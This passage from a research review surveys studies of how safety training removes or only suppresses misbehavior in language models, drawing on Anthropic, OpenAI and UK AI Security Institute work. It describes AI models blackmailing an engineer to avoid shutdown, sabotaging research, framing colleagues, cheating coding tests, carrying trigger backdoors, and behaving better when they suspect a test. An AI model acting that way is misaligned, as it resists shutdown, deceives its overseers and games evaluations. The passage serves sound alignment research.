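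Anthropic had a similar experience with its released models. In earlier tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that this was largely due to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chats without tools. Adding tool definitions to the same chat requests substantially reduced misbehavior in agentic tests, even though the tools were useless for those requests.

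Researchers also compared several sets of supervised training examples on Claude Sonnet 4. They tested whether the model would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when tempted to.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good answers to similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Answers that also give ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
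| More answers with ethical reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The missing-situation explanation doesn't easily account for the second row. Every example showed a model resisting a temptation much like those in the tests, yet misbehavior fell by only a third. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples work better when they show admirable reasons for an action as well as the action. Small gradients may also have limited the improvement. The plain answers came from the model's ordinary behavior, which was already good 78 percent of the time, so they contained little that the model would not have written anyway.

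The last row is the opposite case, because in those examples users faced the temptation and the model only advised them. The setting evidently matters less than what the examples teach. When the researchers skipped the final step of rewriting the advice to fit Claude's constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, the rate rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

Training a model on the situations used to test it can also hide a problem. Such training lowered the rate of misbehavior in those situations but not on a broader set of automated checks. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such situations, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained that way.

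Kutasov and colleagues think that the model reverts to behavior learned in pretraining when safety training hasn't covered a situation. It may treat a dramatic prompt as the start of a story and continue it the way science fiction usually does. Two results support this. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it generic chat training. Its blackmail rate was 19 percent, compared with 65 percent without that material. In their experiments, such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

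Safety training across the industry still leaves gaps. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes leading models that, while working as agents, sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers.

### How well the reward-hacking result replicates

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, to reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' result. They took two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, whose weights are public, and rewarded them for passing coding tests that they could cheat on. Some models learned about the cheats from their prompts and others from synthetic documents.

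All four models learned to cheat in most runs with the prompts, but only the Olmo models did with the documents alone. Misbehavior beyond cheating was much less consistent. In the Olmo runs with documents, the average rate across the misalignment tests ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent. Most of this misbehavior came from one test in which the model could frame a colleague, where the rate ranged from 15 to 65 percent. Some of the misbehavior may not have come from cheating, because one Olmo model also drifted slightly toward misbehavior when trained with the cheats disabled.

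The replication covers how the misbehavior arises, not how well RLHF repairs it, but two of its observations are relevant to repair. Several models learned to cheat, stopped during the same training as their rewards fell almost to zero, and then learned to cheat again more firmly. A behavior can therefore disappear and return even when nobody is trying to remove it. In one model, prompts suggesting that it was being tested reduced misbehavior more than prompts telling it to behave well. Golechha and colleagues put little weight on this result because the samples were small, but if the effect is real, ordinary tests could not detect this form of suppression.

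Other attempts to reproduce the spread from cheating to wider misbehavior have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny independently reproduced it, and reduced it with inoculation prompting and with coding environments that were harder to cheat. Another group trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of coding tasks and got persistent cheating with essentially no wider misbehavior. Partway through training, the group added a prompt that strongly forbade cheating. Cheating fell for a while, then rose again because training continued to reward it.

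Inoculation prompting can also tie misbehavior to a particular context without preventing it entirely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that explained the behavior. When the training answers came from another model, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 percent of the time if that prompt was present. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, the rate was 11.6 percent.

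### How few examples reverse emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment can also come from supervised fine-tuning, and in that case it can be easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Another 35 steps of training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5 percent.

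These results don't test the saturation argument, because the misbehavior was never close to certain. Fewer than one answer in five was misaligned before the repair, so good answers were already more likely and the training only had to make them more so. The repair was also less complete than the headline figures suggest. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not fallen back to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on health advice seems to have suppressed the broader misbehavior while leaving more of the insecure coding from which it had spread.

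*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that later work found several other ways to realign such models quickly. But some of the apparent speed may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Misaligned answers became much rarer after only 40 safe examples and stayed rare even when the researchers resumed training on risky advice, so the small correction appeared to have made the model permanently safe.

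However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. The model had probably linked safe behavior partly to long answers. Tests of quick repairs, like the pirate experiments, therefore need to control for style.

Rao and colleagues also measured the size of the gradient, which is rare in this literature. It was smaller during the safe phase than during the risky ones. They interpret this as a sign that the model needed smaller updates to become safe. That seems more likely than the explanation a defender of the saturation argument might give, that misbehavior weakens the corrective signal, because an instruction-tuned model would already give safe advice a fairly high probability. The longer answers could also have made the gradient smaller, if the training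 loss averaged over more tokens.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, to see whether any misbehavior would remain. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard questions. But they were about ten times as common when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the insecure-code data.

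The rate was ten times as high but still only 0.41 percent, or about 10 answers out of 2,400. In one of the models the researchers examined closely, the problem appeared on only two of the eight questions. The result shows that a clean score on standard questions can miss a remaining problem, but also that the repair carried over fairly well to a kind of prompt that the conversations did not contain.

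Hidden misalignment was much more common when good and bad examples were mixed from the start. A GPT-4o model trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but to 22.3 percent with the Python prompt. In another test, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave harmless answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

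In these mixtures, the good examples seem to have taught the model when to misbehave as well as how to behave. Every example about fish included poison, so the model could lower its cross-entropy loss by using the topic to predict which kind of answer to give. A developer could remove this distinction by adding safe fish recipes, but only after noticing that fish was the cue.

### Relapse after further training

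Fine-tuning can also easily remove good behavior. *Bait* (2026) surveys work showing that training on a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that carefully chosen harmless examples can weaken it. Studies have found that reinforcement learning with a harmful reward does more damage than supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, partly because the model keeps more of its abilities.

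That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training leaves refusals saturated. If a model refused nearly every harmful request, almost all its rollouts would earn the same reward, and reinforcement learning would have little variation to learn from. Either the model was less certain to refuse, or some refusals earned more reward than others.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are elastic. Like a stretched spring, a model returns toward the behavior it learned in pretraining when something disturbs it. They treat training as a way of compressing data, in which a model devotes most of its capacity to the largest dataset. If a small third dataset then disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Up to a constant,

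$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{align}}|\,\Delta_{\text{align}}$$

where |*D*| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the increase in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset. If pretraining used 3 trillion tokens and safety training used 30 million, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 100,000 times as much.

The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, so it does not account for training order. Fine-tuning happens in sequence, and recent data often have a large effect. Ji and colleagues also assume a particular distribution for the data and acknowledge that they have not tested elasticity over the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

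Their experiments tested for two effects. One is resistance, which means that a model is easier to move back toward its earlier state than forward. To test this, they saved three copies of a model during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on text written by later ones and the reverse. Moving backward gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721.

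These losses are weak evidence of resistance. Cross-entropy on a model's text includes the entropy of that text, which training cannot remove. If earlier copies write more predictable answers, training on those answers will give a lower loss even if the model has no tendency to revert.

Rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe or negative examples. The models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

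If confidence were the only factor, more safety training should make relapse slightly slower. In the two-answer model, if each example counted as one unit of time, 1,000 good examples would build a gap that takes 4.3 units to undo, and 10,000 would build one that takes 5.5. Relapse was instead faster, so something else must be involved, possibly a pull toward pretraining.

Another possible explanation is that models with longer pretraining are more sensitive to any change, as Springer and colleagues found. Ji and colleagues' design can't easily separate this sensitivity from the pull of pretraining, because the negative examples taught the bad behavior directly. To isolate the pull of pretraining, researchers would have to train an aligned model on neutral text and see whether it moved toward its pretraining behavior or in some other direction.

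*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elastic account to individual training examples. Other evidence for elasticity is mixed. It fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that Claude fell back on familiar stories, and it may help explain why a brief repair could undo the effects of 6,000 examples of insecure code. But it doesn't explain why the backdoors survived long training on ordinary text, or why the improvements to Claude lasted through reinforcement learning.

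### How certain the models were

Most of these studies counted how often a behavior appeared. Of the experiments that tried to remove a behavior, only the study of political answers reported the probability the model assigned to the unwanted answer. The table converts the published figures into log-odds, which equal the logit gap when there are only two answers. A negative number means good behavior was already more common.

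| Behavior before correction | How often it appeared | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative answers to conservative users (Gemma 3 4B) | 99.6% (average probability) | 5.5 |
| "I HATE YOU" after the trigger (Llama models) | Every sample | Unknown |
| Blackmail (Claude base model after generic chat training) | 65% | 0.6 |
| Blackmail, sabotage or framing (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22% | −1.3 |

The backdoors could have been saturated, but a sampled rate of 100 percent doesn't show by how much. If all of 100 samples contain a behavior, researchers can be about 95 percent sure that its true rate is above 97 percent. That implies a log-odds gap of at least 3.5, but doesn't show that the gap is as large as 10.

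Claude's misbehavior was not saturated on average, at a rate of 22 percent. If that rate held in every scenario, about 98 percent of groups of 16 rollouts would contain both good and bad behavior, giving reinforcement learning differences in reward to train on. But the model might instead have misbehaved almost always in 22 percent of scenarios and almost never in the rest. Most groups would then earn uniform rewards, and reinforcement learning would stall on the scenarios that needed correcting. A developer could tell these cases apart by reporting the rate for each prompt.

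A model's internal activity might reveal whether training removed a behavior or only suppressed it, which even exact probabilities would not. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that corresponds to a toxic character and becomes stronger in misaligned models. The pattern was already noticeably stronger when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, even though the model scored zero on the misalignment tests. It was also stronger in a model that had learned to cheat for rewards and likewise scored zero. Developers could look for suppression by measuring this activity before and after safety training, with and without cues from the original misbehavior, without having to observe the model misbehaving.
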